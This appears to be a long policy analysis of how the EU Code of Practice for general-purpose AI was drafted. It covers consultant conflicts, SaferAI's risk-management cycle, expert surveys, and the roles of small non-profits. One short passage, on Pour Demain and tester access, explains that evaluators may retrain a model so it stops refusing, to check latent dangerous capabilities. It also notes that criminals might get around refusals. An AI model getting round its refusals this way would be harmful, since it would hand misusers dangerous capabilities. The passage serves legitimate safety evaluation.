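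Officials can reasonably ask a company whether it can carry out a measure, but the AI Office could have sent the same text to the plenary on the same day with a short deadline for comments. Instead, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, other participants had to wait for workshops on 2 and 3 July, which would present a final code with copyright provisions that nobody had circulated. A week later, members of the European Parliament from several parties protested at "last-minute removal of key areas", as Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex.

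Torchio and Goodger still concluded that the Commission had mostly managed the drafting skilfully. They recommended official rules for writing future codes, with more transparency and fairer representation. In their brief, they thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their contributions, so they must have heard the non-profits' grievances before reaching that fairly generous verdict.

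### The complaint about the consultants

To help run the process, the AI Office hired a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The call had described such work as logistical and administrative, "such as consolidating inputs". Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarized the written comments that went into the drafting.

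Summarizing submissions is more sensitive than booking meetings. The thirteen unpaid drafters could not easily have read everything that hundreds of participants sent them, so a point left out of the summary might never have reached them.

All three contractors had ties to model providers. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, which paid between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

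Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that they would file the complaint on 4 June 2025. The two groups argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules, and that the Commission's tender excluded contractors with conflicting interests that could harm the work. The Ombudsman had already warned in a 2020 case against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. *GPAI Code of Conduct* (Table.Media, 2025) also reported the groups' claim that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions.

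The complaint raises a fair question about the contract, but the published evidence doesn't show that the consultants did anything wrong. The investigation gives no example of a summary that left out or distorted a comment. Wavestone also advised companies on complying with the AI Act, so it could have earned money from a strict code as well as a weak one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest, though he thought they could be a political problem. He wanted to know whether the contractors had declared the ties and whether the Commission had checked.

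The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision. In 2026 the office had three open inquiries on AI, none of them about the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One does concern the code, but it began with a complaint from a member of the European Parliament about possible gaps between the code and the Act, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. By the time of The Brussels Times' report, the code had been in use for months, so even a finding against the Commission would have come too late to affect the drafting.

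### Staying or walking out

Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organization, left the process on 2 April 2025, three weeks after the third draft. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations* quotes the organization as giving two reasons, the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process". Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the draft contained no concrete measure against the dangers AI poses to reliable information. He also said "We have not been heard" and that his organization would not play the useful idiot, according to *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025).

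Others had the same doubts but stayed. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that organizations let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result by staying involved, but feared that the minimum requirements would fall further if they left. The European Writers' Council also stayed, but complained to the Commission's vice-president about a "rushed procedure" and publicized the watchdogs' findings in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

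Reporters Without Borders chose a good time to leave the drafting. The last round of written comments had just closed, so it had already used most of its access. If it had left in November, it would have missed two more rounds, and fewer journalists would have been interested. A week before it left, the Act's former negotiators wrote to the Commission to protest that the third draft made the assessment of some risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, so the departure of a well-known organization gave the press a second reason to cover the same complaint.

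An organization can leave the drafting process only once, and threatening to leave works only if the Commission wants it to stay. The Commission needed large providers to sign the code, but it did not need any particular non-profit. A famous press freedom group could at least embarrass the Commission by leaving. If a small think tank specializing in risk management had left, hardly anyone outside the working groups would have noticed, and the chairs would have lost a source of useful technical suggestions.

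WITNESS took part in the drafting until the end. In March it endorsed civil society's criticism of the third draft. In July it called the final version more balanced than the earlier ones, but objected that the Commission had put the private sector's interests first.

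## Proposing risk-management rules for the code

Most participants had little chance to speak at the working groups' meetings, so their influence on the code depended on what they sent in writing. The drafters could do little with a general appeal to take risks seriously, since Article 55 already contained one. They needed measures that specified what a provider had to do and when, in enough detail for the AI Office to check.

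SaferAI, a Paris non-profit, proposed risk-management measures that other dangerous industries had used for decades. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapted them to the most capable AI models. It came out in February 2025, a few weeks after written comments on the code's second draft had closed and a few weeks before the third draft appeared. It is hard to prove that the paper changed the code, but it explains in detail what SaferAI wanted.

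### The risk-management cycle

In his August 2025 talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) pointed out that the chemical, aviation and nuclear industries handle very different dangers but have ended up with much the same procedure. In SaferAI's version, a developer has six things to do:

1. Identify the risks. The developer starts from dangers already known from research. It also has people test the model without a fixed list of things to look for, and writes scenarios of how the model could lead to real harm.
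2. Analyze them. The developer estimates how likely and how severe each scenario is. Nuclear engineers use event trees, which follow a fault forward to its consequences, and fault trees, which work backward from an accident to its causes.
3. Set what is acceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.
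4. Mitigate. The developer protects the model against theft and misuse until the remaining risk is below the limit.
5. Monitor. It repeats the tests during training and after release, because new tools and techniques can make a finished model more capable.
6. Assign responsibility. A named executive manages each risk, a risk officer who doesn't make the release decision can challenge it, and the board and auditors check both of them.

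Companies often object that such rules delay releases. According to the paper, however, a developer can do most of the work before the final training run, including describing the scenarios, setting the limits and planning the safeguards. Afterwards it only has to measure what the model can do and check for anything unexpected.

In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable level of risk. Campos and colleagues wanted the same for AI, through a democratic process, and thought companies should set and document their own limits in the meantime. They knew of no developer that had explicitly done so.

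### From a tolerated risk to a safeguard

Engineers can't directly measure the probability of a disaster, so a limit such as "1% a year" is no use to them on its own. SaferAI therefore proposed translating the limit into the model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities and the strength of its safeguards, both of which a company can measure.

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. The harm is a cyberattack in which a criminal group uses the model to cause more than €500 million in damage. The company tolerates a 1% chance of this per year. Experts estimate that 20 groups will try, and that each group's chance of success depends on the model's score on a hacking test:

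| Model's score | One group's yearly chance of success with the model's full help | Yearly risk without safeguards | Share of groups the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.05% | 1% | None |
| 60% | 0.5% | About 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 5% | About 64% | 99% |

At a score of 40%, the risk is 20 × 0.05% = 1%, which is the limit. At any higher score, the risk exceeds the limit unless the company adds safeguards. At 60%, safeguards that stop nine groups in ten bring the risk back to 20 × 0.5% × 10% = 1%. At 80%, they must stop 99 in 100. If the company can only show that its safeguards stop 95, the remaining risk is about 5%, and it must hold the model back until it has better safeguards.

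Once a company sets any two of the tolerated risk, the score and the safeguard level, they determine the third. Campos and colleagues add that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice they can mainly vary how capable the model is.

### Rating the companies

SaferAI also used its framework to grade developers. Its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* introduced a scale that rated scores above 4 out of 5 as "strong", and every company scored far below that. SaferAI published new ratings in July 2025, a week after the code came out. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI scored the companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria, giving 0% if a framework didn't mention a principle and 100% for exemplary practice.

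In SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 53% if it adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry, according to the ratings page quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*. This figure is useful for drafting rules because it suggests that Anthropic could have improved its score by half by copying its competitors. A score above 53% would have required practices new to all of the companies.

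The ratings have limits. SaferAI wrote the criteria itself and gave companies no credit for practices they hadn't published. Campos thought some companies were probably estimating risks internally but not disclosing this for fear of bad publicity. SaferAI also advises developers, and it co-wrote the safety framework of G42, an Emirati AI company.

Henry Papadatos, Campos's co-author, compared company practice with the code more directly in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). No company's framework fully covered the four risks that the code requires companies to address. Anthropic's didn't address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Companies also tended to measure what a model could do without estimating how likely anyone was to be harmed.

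### The final chapter, step by step

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has ten commitments. They follow the same cycle as SaferAI's paper but usually leave more decisions to the provider.

**Identification.** A provider must consider risks beyond the four compulsory ones, such as threats to privacy, public mental health or democratic processes, and decide whether they are systemic. It must then write scenarios for each risk it has identified. This measure is one sentence long and requires only that the number and detail of the scenarios be "appropriate". Campos still thought it was very important, because Meta was almost the only company that had published any scenarios. Without a scenario, an outsider can't judge whether a threshold is too high. In the invented example, only the scenario connects a hacking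 score with €500 million in damage.

**Estimates.** A provider may estimate the likelihood and severity of a risk as a range. Campos gave the example of a 1 to 10% chance that somebody misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. But the code also accepts a single word such as "moderate", from which nobody can work out how strong a safeguard needs to be. SaferAI's paper was stricter, allowing a company to describe the harm in words but calling for a number for the probability.

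**Thresholds.** For each of the four compulsory risks, the provider must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin and forecast when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), where one of the code's vice-chairs worked, argued that defining an unacceptable level "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". Under the code, the provider's own staff make that decision and must justify it to the AI Office, with no common limit like the one for aircraft.

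**The decision to proceed.** The measure bars providers from going ahead with development or release when a model's risks are unacceptable. A provider that finds such a risk must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Campos read this as ruling out a clause in Anthropic's policy that let the company rely on short-term safeguards when its long-term ones weren't ready. That reading seems too strong, because the measure doesn't exclude temporary safeguards that work.

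The code lets providers choose safeguards against misuse from a list or use others, as long as the safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Its rules against model theft are more specific and require providers to plan for dishonest insiders and for outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million. According to Campos, Anthropic removed protection against insiders from its own security standard ten days before it released Claude Opus 4, probably in part because providing it was harder than the company had expected.

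After release, the provider has to monitor how people use the model and report serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Papadatos regretted that the code does not cover models used only inside a company, because researchers worried about loss of control consider those models a major source of danger.

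The part on responsibility surprised Campos most, because it differed most from what companies were doing. A provider can meet the main measure by giving oversight to a board committee, making executives answer for the risks their own departments create, and appointing another executive, who doesn't run research or products, to monitor those risks. Internal auditors check the arrangement. Apart from some relief for small companies, this is close to the structure in SaferAI's paper.

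### External evaluation and its exemptions

Campos and colleagues wanted outsiders to vet a developer's testing methods and run their own tests. The code requires outside testing before release, with two exemptions. Neither Parliament nor the Council had managed to put such a requirement into the Act. The testers must be financially independent of the provider, and the provider must give them enough access and time. For most risks, 20 working days is enough.

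A provider doesn't need outside testers for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Campos gave the example of a company that releases three sizes of the same model and sensibly does the full assessment on the largest and very little on the others. But the comparison model can also be one that was on the market before the code came out, even if it never went through the code's full assessment. The provider only has to know that model well and have no other reason to think it unsafe.

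The other exemption is for providers that can't find qualified testers. A provider that has searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption addresses Google's complaint from 2023 that there might be too few testers, but it also means that a shortage weakens the rule. The strict definition of independence makes a shortage more likely, since a small testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer probably wouldn't qualify.

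### What 76 experts thought would work

On 14 November 2024, the day the first draft of the code came out, researchers led by Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute published *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a survey on which measures reduce systemic risk (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024). They began with a literature review and piloted a list of 37 measures with 15 people at a conference. They then cut the list to 27 and sent it to 303 experts on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination and weapons of mass destruction.

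The experts rated how well each measure would work against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats such as chemical and biological weapons, and discrimination. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together. The researchers recommended the eight measures that did well in both the ratings and the selections. The percentages below show the share of experts who agreed that a measure would work, from its lowest-scoring risk to its highest.

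| Measure | Experts who agreed | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports and security information | 70–91% | Incident reports to authorities, with deadlines |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Required |
| Outside audits of the model before release | 62–87% | Required, with two exemptions |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Mentioned only as a sign of a healthy culture |
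| Outside check of the company's own testing | 63–83% | Not required |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59–79% | Required in some form |
| Limits set by a third party | 51–78% | Providers set their own |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | One option among several |

Almost two-thirds of the experts put outside audits in their top ten, more than chose any other measure. The code differs most clearly from the experts' answers in how it treats whistleblowers and who sets the limits. Campos called the lack of whistleblower protection one of the code's biggest failures. He said the first three drafts had included it and guessed that a large company had got it removed, though he wasn't sure. A separate EU directive gives whistleblowers some protection.

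The survey is decent evidence of what safety researchers and academics believed, but much weaker evidence of what works. Only 76 people completed it, a quarter of those invited. Six of them worked in industry, out of about 52 industry experts on the original list, so the survey included very few of the people who would have had to carry out the measures. The researchers also told respondents to assume that each measure was compulsory, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator, and most measures sound good under those conditions. They didn't ask what the measures would cost.

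The finding that at least 91% of the experts considered every measure feasible should also be read with caution, because the researchers counted everyone who didn't mark a measure as "not feasible" as thinking it feasible. Some of those experts may not have known whether it was.

### Are the estimates just guesses?

Estimates of how likely a language model is to cause harm are largely guesses. An aviation regulator can check its risk limit against decades of flights, but nobody has comparable records of disasters caused by language models. Campos and colleagues admit in a footnote that linking a capability score to a probability of harm "remains challenging". They suggest surveying experts repeatedly and grounding the experts' answers in test results, which makes the guesses better informed.

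In the invented example, if 100 groups tried to misuse the model instead of 20, the safeguards at a score of 60% would have to stop 98% of them instead of 90%. A company could easily be that far off in estimating how many groups would try.

The science of AI risk management was still incomplete in 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists unsolved problems at each stage of the process. In September, SaferAI published Jackson, Raman and colleagues' *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts and ended with an agenda of open questions.

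But a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, even if it hasn't written down a number. If it writes down an estimate, others can find the assumption about 20 groups and dispute it. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust precise figures and insist on a wide safety margin, but a much weaker reason to make no estimate. The code's drafters were probably right to allow ranges, though an estimate of "moderate" is too vague to dispute.

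SaferAI also stood to gain from this part of the code. Providers must use "state-of-the-art" methods, which the code defines as going beyond best practice, so the AI Office can expect better methods as researchers develop them. Campos thought a good new method might become an official expectation within eight to twelve months. He said progress would be easiest in risk modelling and risk estimation, and that SaferAI was working on both.

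### Do process rules reward paperwork?

A company could write an excellent framework, fill in every report and still release a dangerous model. Campos and colleagues themselves warned that without independent checks, risk management can become "purely performative". In August 2025, METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, released a free template for a safety framework, based mainly on the code, with example wording and blanks for the company to fill in. The template makes the documents easier to produce, both for small providers and for companies that want to do as little as possible.

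Campos answered that the code makes a company pursue the goal of keeping risks acceptable. Each measure serves that broader commitment, so a provider can't defend itself merely by showing that it completed a required step. The provider must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of model inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Campos conceded that a dishonest company could pick flattering samples, but it would be breaking the rules and would have to keep doing so.

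The objection is stronger where providers set the standard by which the AI Office judges them. Martino Lena (2026) argued in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers still partly define what counts as compliance, and that nobody requires them to disclose when they decided to stop testing or why. She proposed a public taxonomy of such choices. A company with a very high threshold can follow every step of the code and never have to stop. The AI Office can reject the company's justification, but it then has to argue about that particular threshold, whereas an aviation inspector can point to a common limit.

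### Campos's forecast for mid-2026

In his August 2025 talk, Campos predicted visible effects by mid-2026. His "rough guess" was that companies would have to fulfil about 75% of the commitments by then. He also said that enforcement for new models had begun that month. In fact, only the companies' duties had begun, and they could not be fined until shortly after mid-2026.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute concluded that the frameworks still had "weak teeth", even though it had worked on these rules and might have had an interest in reporting success. Some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

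It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the code. Meta updated its framework without ever signing the code, perhaps because of the Act itself or the American deadlines. Some of the clearest progress also came from companies near the bottom, although Campos had expected the code to do more for the best companies than for the worst. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, reported that Meta and xAI had already taken "meaningful steps" towards structured frameworks, although the institute thought Meta's threshold for acting was too high.

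Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In July, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review, possibly the same index, which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. At the end of that month, OpenAI explained how its practices matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). By the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside testers, though *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about the science and the testers' independence.

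Incident reporting looks less promising. In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirms that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a recently discovered security incident. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, so OpenAI may not have broken it, but the code was meant to settle such questions.

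Campos was right that there would be visible effects, at least on paper. Outsiders can't check his figure of 75%, because the full reports go only to the AI Office. Companies may not even have known exactly how to meet the commitment that had surprised him most. In October 2026, the European Commission published a study of how to interpret that commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It includes a detailed checklist for providers and compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries.

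## Choosing a role as a small organization: Interface, the Centre for Future Generations and Pour Demain

SaferAI worked on one subject, so it could design a whole risk management system for the code. Most non-profits had less time and fewer people for this work. An employee of one non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the big technology companies had more policy staff than all civil society organizations combined. Even if that was an exaggeration, a group with two or three people working on AI couldn't comment on everything and had to pick a task.

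Interface began by explaining the technology to lawmakers and later argued for a single measure in the code, external testing. Pour Demain worked on a narrower part of that measure. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published mostly on what Europe should do about AI besides writing rules for models.

### Interface's map of risks

In July 2023, when the trilogues had just begun and Interface still used the name Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, Maham and Küspert (2023), in *Governing General Purpose AI*, sorted nine risks into three categories:

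- **Unreliability:** discrimination and stereotypes, misinformation and privacy violations, and accidents.
- **Misuse:** cyber crime, biological threats, and political uses such as surveillance and disinformation.
- **Systemic risks:** concentration of economic power, the spread of a few developers' values, and disruption when people adopt AI faster than society can adapt.

Maham and Küspert wanted officials to see the whole range of risks before settling on rules, and drafted no amendments. They illustrated the risks with recent incidents, such as false legal documents from ChatGPT that appeared in court. They thought a strong AI Act was essential but not enough, and suggested adding redistributive policies, funding for safety research and international agreements. They left policymakers to decide which of the nine risks mattered most.

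Companies that sign the final code must assess four risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Accidents and political misuse overlap with the other two, loss of control and harmful manipulation. None of the three risks that Maham and Küspert called systemic is among the four. They used the word for harms that arise because a few companies supply a technology everybody uses. Concentration of economic power, one of their three, fits that meaning much better than it fits the Act's definition of systemic risk.

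### The supply chain

Sabrina Küspert had already written about the supply chain in February 2023, in *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, with Nicolas Moës of The Future Society and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research institute that published the article. It compared the two main ways of releasing a model. A developer can keep the model on its own computers and let customers use it through an API, a connection between two programs, or publish it for anyone to download.

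The difference matters to a firm that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model. If the firm uses the model through an API, the developer may limit how far the firm can test or retrain it. If the firm downloads an open model, it can examine and change the parameters, provided it has the computing power. The developer can log what customers do through an API and cut off those who misuse the model, but it loses that control once it publishes the model.

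Küspert and colleagues concluded that requirements for design, quality and reliability should be the same for both kinds of release, so that the law wouldn't distort the market, but that authorities could check compliance in different ways. They also listed less common arrangements, such as a consulting firm reselling models under its own name, to show how quickly rules tied to today's business models could go out of date.

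Parliament's Article 28b, which followed four months later, took the same approach, but the final Act gives open models without systemic risk lighter duties. The earlier article also raised the question of where regulators would find enough technical expertise to oversee these models, which Interface later returned to. But it includes a disclaimer that its views are personal and not necessarily those of the writers' organizations, so it isn't evidence that the three shared a position.

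### Interface on outside testing

By 2025 Interface was making a much more specific demand. On 20 March, nine days after the third draft of the code, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that the code should by default require outside assessment before release. A provider would be exempt only if it had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. Lisa Soder worked for Interface and Amin Oueslati for The Future Society.

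They argued mainly that a company has a conflict of interest when it tests its own general-purpose model. Testers have a lot of freedom in choosing the method, and a company that wants to release the model has a reason to choose a lenient one. They pointed out that EU law requires independent checks of syringes and boilers, and yearly audits of very large online platforms, even though few auditors had experience with platforms when that rule began.

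They also named Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as examples of what happens when companies check themselves. Enron and Wirecard are awkward choices, because outside auditors approved their accounts for years. The two cases are better evidence for another of the paper's recommendations, that the AI Office should accredit and supervise the assessors.

A second argument addressed worries about European competitiveness. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up renting a model from a large American company has to take the terms on offer. If an independent assessor has already examined the model, the start-up can rely on that work. This is a good argument, though the start-up would still have to test its own product. Soder and Oueslati also expected compulsory testing to help small model providers by making the market for assessors larger and cheaper. That might happen eventually,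 but the first small provider to need an assessor would have to pay before prices fell.

The final code resembles their proposal quite closely. It suggests that providers looking for testers hold a public call for 20 working days, which matches the four weeks in the proposal. Soder and Oueslati had not proposed the code's other exemption, for models comparable to an earlier one. The resemblance is not proof that the drafters took the four weeks from them, but few other papers from these organizations can be compared with the code so precisely.

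### Can the AI Office use its powers?

After the code came out, Interface turned to enforcement. In a July 2025 brief, Soder and Prović advised the AI Office to hire experts directly from technology companies and leading research institutions, as the British AI Safety Institute had done. They also wanted the office to update the code on a regular schedule, and warned that the office would need political backing against pressure from the US government.

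They thought the compute threshold might cover too much. The code's drafters meant the Safety and Security chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 providers at a time, but about 33 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations. The first figure counts companies and the second counts models, and a large developer can easily have several models above the threshold, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, if the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow, it will cover more companies, including some the drafters did not intend to cover.

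Soder and Prović also noticed that the EU whistleblower directive, which the code refers to, probably doesn't protect employees outside the EU. This is a practical problem because most of the people who could report a dangerous model work in the United States.

Ema Prović was an officer at the AI Office when she co-wrote the brief, and the Commission had the right to review it. This may have made the brief's account of the drafting process more favourable, although she and her co-author also listed the AI Office's weaknesses.

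### Pour Demain and what a tester is allowed to see

Pour Demain started with Swiss policy. Weblaw's author page for David Marti, who heads Pour Demain's AI work, lists a 2022 white paper on monitoring AI and a 2023 study of AI in Switzerland's critical infrastructure. In November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Marti and a co-author argued in the newspaper *NZZ* that Switzerland needed a clearer view of AI.

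Switzerland has no vote in the Council of the EU, so a Swiss organization like Pour Demain has to work in Brussels to change an EU law, rather than through its own government. Before joining Pour Demain, Jimmy Farrell had worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of Parliament's Internal Market committee, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jimmy Farrell*. Hiring someone who watched the committee write the law saves a small group a great deal of effort. Pour Demain's staff also contributed to international work. For example, the OECD thanked Farrell, among many other experts, for his help with a paper on AI incidents.

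On the code, Pour Demain concentrated on how much of a model an outside tester should be able to see. OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations* summarizes a Pour Demain brief that called for a combination of three kinds of access:

- **Black-box access** lets the tester type in questions and read the answers, much as a customer does.
- **De facto white-box access** lets the tester run analyses on the model's internal workings, or retrain it, while the model stays on the company's computers.
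- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about the model, such as how the company trained it and what its own tests found.

Suppose a tester asks a model how to make a pathogen more contagious, and the model refuses. With black-box access alone, it is hard to tell whether the model could have answered. If it could, a criminal may find a way around the refusal. A tester who can retrain the model to stop refusing can ask again and see whether it gives a correct answer. One who can also read the training records can check whether the developer removed dangerous material from the data.

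In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argued at greater length that testers have to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks. It also addressed the objection, similar to one Google had raised in 2023, that every outsider with deep access is another way for a model or a trade secret to leak. The Pour Demain brief answered this objection partly with technology, citing OpenMined's work with the British AI Safety Institute on secure evaluation. OpenMined praised the brief, but it develops such tools and so isn't a disinterested party.

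The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues pointed out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026). They wrote that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. Alejandro Tlaie, who had been independent when he wrote with Farrell, was by then at Pour Demain. His co-authors came from research groups in Britain and the United States.

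This result is disappointing for Pour Demain. A company could still give its testers little more access than a customer gets and call that appropriate. The AI Office will have to decide whether to accept this, and Pour Demain can help it decide, having spent two years on the question.

### The Centre for Future Generations: scenarios and a laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is the largest of the three. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists staff equivalent to 35 full-time employees and spending of about €7.3 million, but advanced AI is only one of CFG's four programmes, alongside biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. CFG describes its role as a "back office to policymakers" and says it both advises them and advocates particular solutions.

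CFG's distinctive method is foresight, which means working out several possible futures instead of predicting one. In June 2025 it published five scenarios for AI:

- **Plateau**, in which progress slows.
- **Takeoff**, in which AI systems automate their own improvement.
- **Big AI**, in which a few companies dominate the market.
- **Arms Race**, in which the United States and China compete.
- **Diplomacy**, in which countries cooperate.

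The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* then drew twenty policy options from the five scenarios. Its reasoning is that a government that plans for only one scenario will be unprepared for the others, so it should look for measures that work in several. For instance, training officials to test models would be useful in all five, whereas a treaty on AI would be much less useful if the great powers won't cooperate.

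This helps an official who has to choose a policy before knowing how the technology will develop. Its contribution to the GPAI rules is less clear. CFG reports that the Commission's 2025 foresight report drew on some of its thinking, but that thinking was about jobs. CFG also quotes Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser, as saying that nobody else was using foresight for digital policy. His endorsement is useful because he helped negotiate the Act, though CFG chose which endorsements to print.

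CFG's biggest AI project was its proposal for a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded European laboratory named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments pay for together. CFG published an institutional blueprint for it in January 2025, discussed it at a Euractiv workshop the same month, and promoted an international version in Washington. CFG credits the blueprint with helping move the idea "to the top of the EU agenda".

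By CFG's own account, however, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had raised the idea in 2024, before CFG wrote either of its two reports on it. CFG was therefore adding detail to a proposal that already had her support. This makes its claim of influence more modest, but the choice of task was shrewd, because a politician who has announced an idea usually needs someone to work out how it would function.

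A public laboratory wouldn't replace rules for companies, and if it put a model above the compute threshold on the market, it would presumably have to follow those rules itself. CFG had defended such rules in its 2023 article on foundation models. Its Enforcement Tracker collects evidence on how the EU applies its data protection rules, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act. The tracker can't have recorded any fines under the GPAI rules in 2025, because the Commission couldn't yet impose them. Now that the Commission can, a record of this kind could help to answer Interface's question about whether the AI Office uses its powers.

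### Comparing the choices

Working on one clause had clear advantages for a group with a handful of staff. Two people can learn nearly everything about outside testing, and the drafters had reason to listen to them because few others had done so. Soder and Oueslati called outside testing arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting. An anonymous non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to it was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Both may be right, since they were probably thinking of different chapters. If so, outside testing was a good subject for a small group because it was disputed enough to need defenders but easier to defend than copyright.

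Work on a specific clause may lose its use if the clause is dropped. A broad paper such as Interface's risk map stays useful for longer and can help officials in any institution, but it contains no wording that a drafter can copy into a text.

All three organizations went beyond analysis. Interface went from describing risks to telling the Commission what the code "must" contain, and CFG lists advocacy as part of its mission. But open letters were not their main publications. A small group can easily sign a letter, but its signature adds little unless the group is well known. Technical papers suited Interface and Pour Demain better, because a drafter could use them without having heard of either organization. CFG relied more on meetings, including private technical events, which are probably a good way to advise officials but leave outsiders little to examine.

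Interface was the only one of the three based in the capital of a large member state. This could have been useful in November 2023, when Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models. But its main publications on the subject addressed the EU institutions, and there is little public record of what it said to German ministries.

All three groups wanted the law to put duties on model developers, and Interface's work on who should test models complemented Pour Demain's on what testers should see. They differed more about what Europe should build. Soder and Oueslati doubted that Europe's advantage would come from "pouring hundreds of billions into building the largest foundational models", and expected more from companies using existing models. CFG was promoting a large public laboratory. A government could do both, but the two proposals would compete for money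 and researchers.

### Their work in 2026

*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, April 2026) concerns the code's requirement that signatories meet the "state of the art". Farrell, Soder and Oueslati wrote it with fourteen others, including Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and Marta Ziosi, one of the code's vice-chairs. Working together made sense at this stage because an interpretation that many specialists share is harder for a company to dismiss.

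Soder has since become a policy officer at the AI Office, where she works on best practices for frontier AI developers, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Lisa Soder*. The AI Office gained some of the expertise she had said it needed, and Interface lost the main author of its work on the code. Maham and Küspert had also left. Interface's *Our Analyses, Policy Briefs and other Publications* also includes several pieces on AI workers and where they move, a subject less dependent on what happens to the code. A small organization's position on a technical question often depends on one or two people, and the organization may have to choose a new role when they leave.

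CFG wrote in July 2026 that it wanted to turn its earlier proposals into institutions and keep human control of AI on the agenda. It was asking how much an AI system should decide for itself in areas such as welfare and military targeting, which brings it closer to the rights groups' concerns. CFG's part in the code is harder to trace than that of the other two organizations. Its annual report describes its AI work in 2025, the year the Commission published the code, but does not mention the code.

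## Commenting on the drafts of the code

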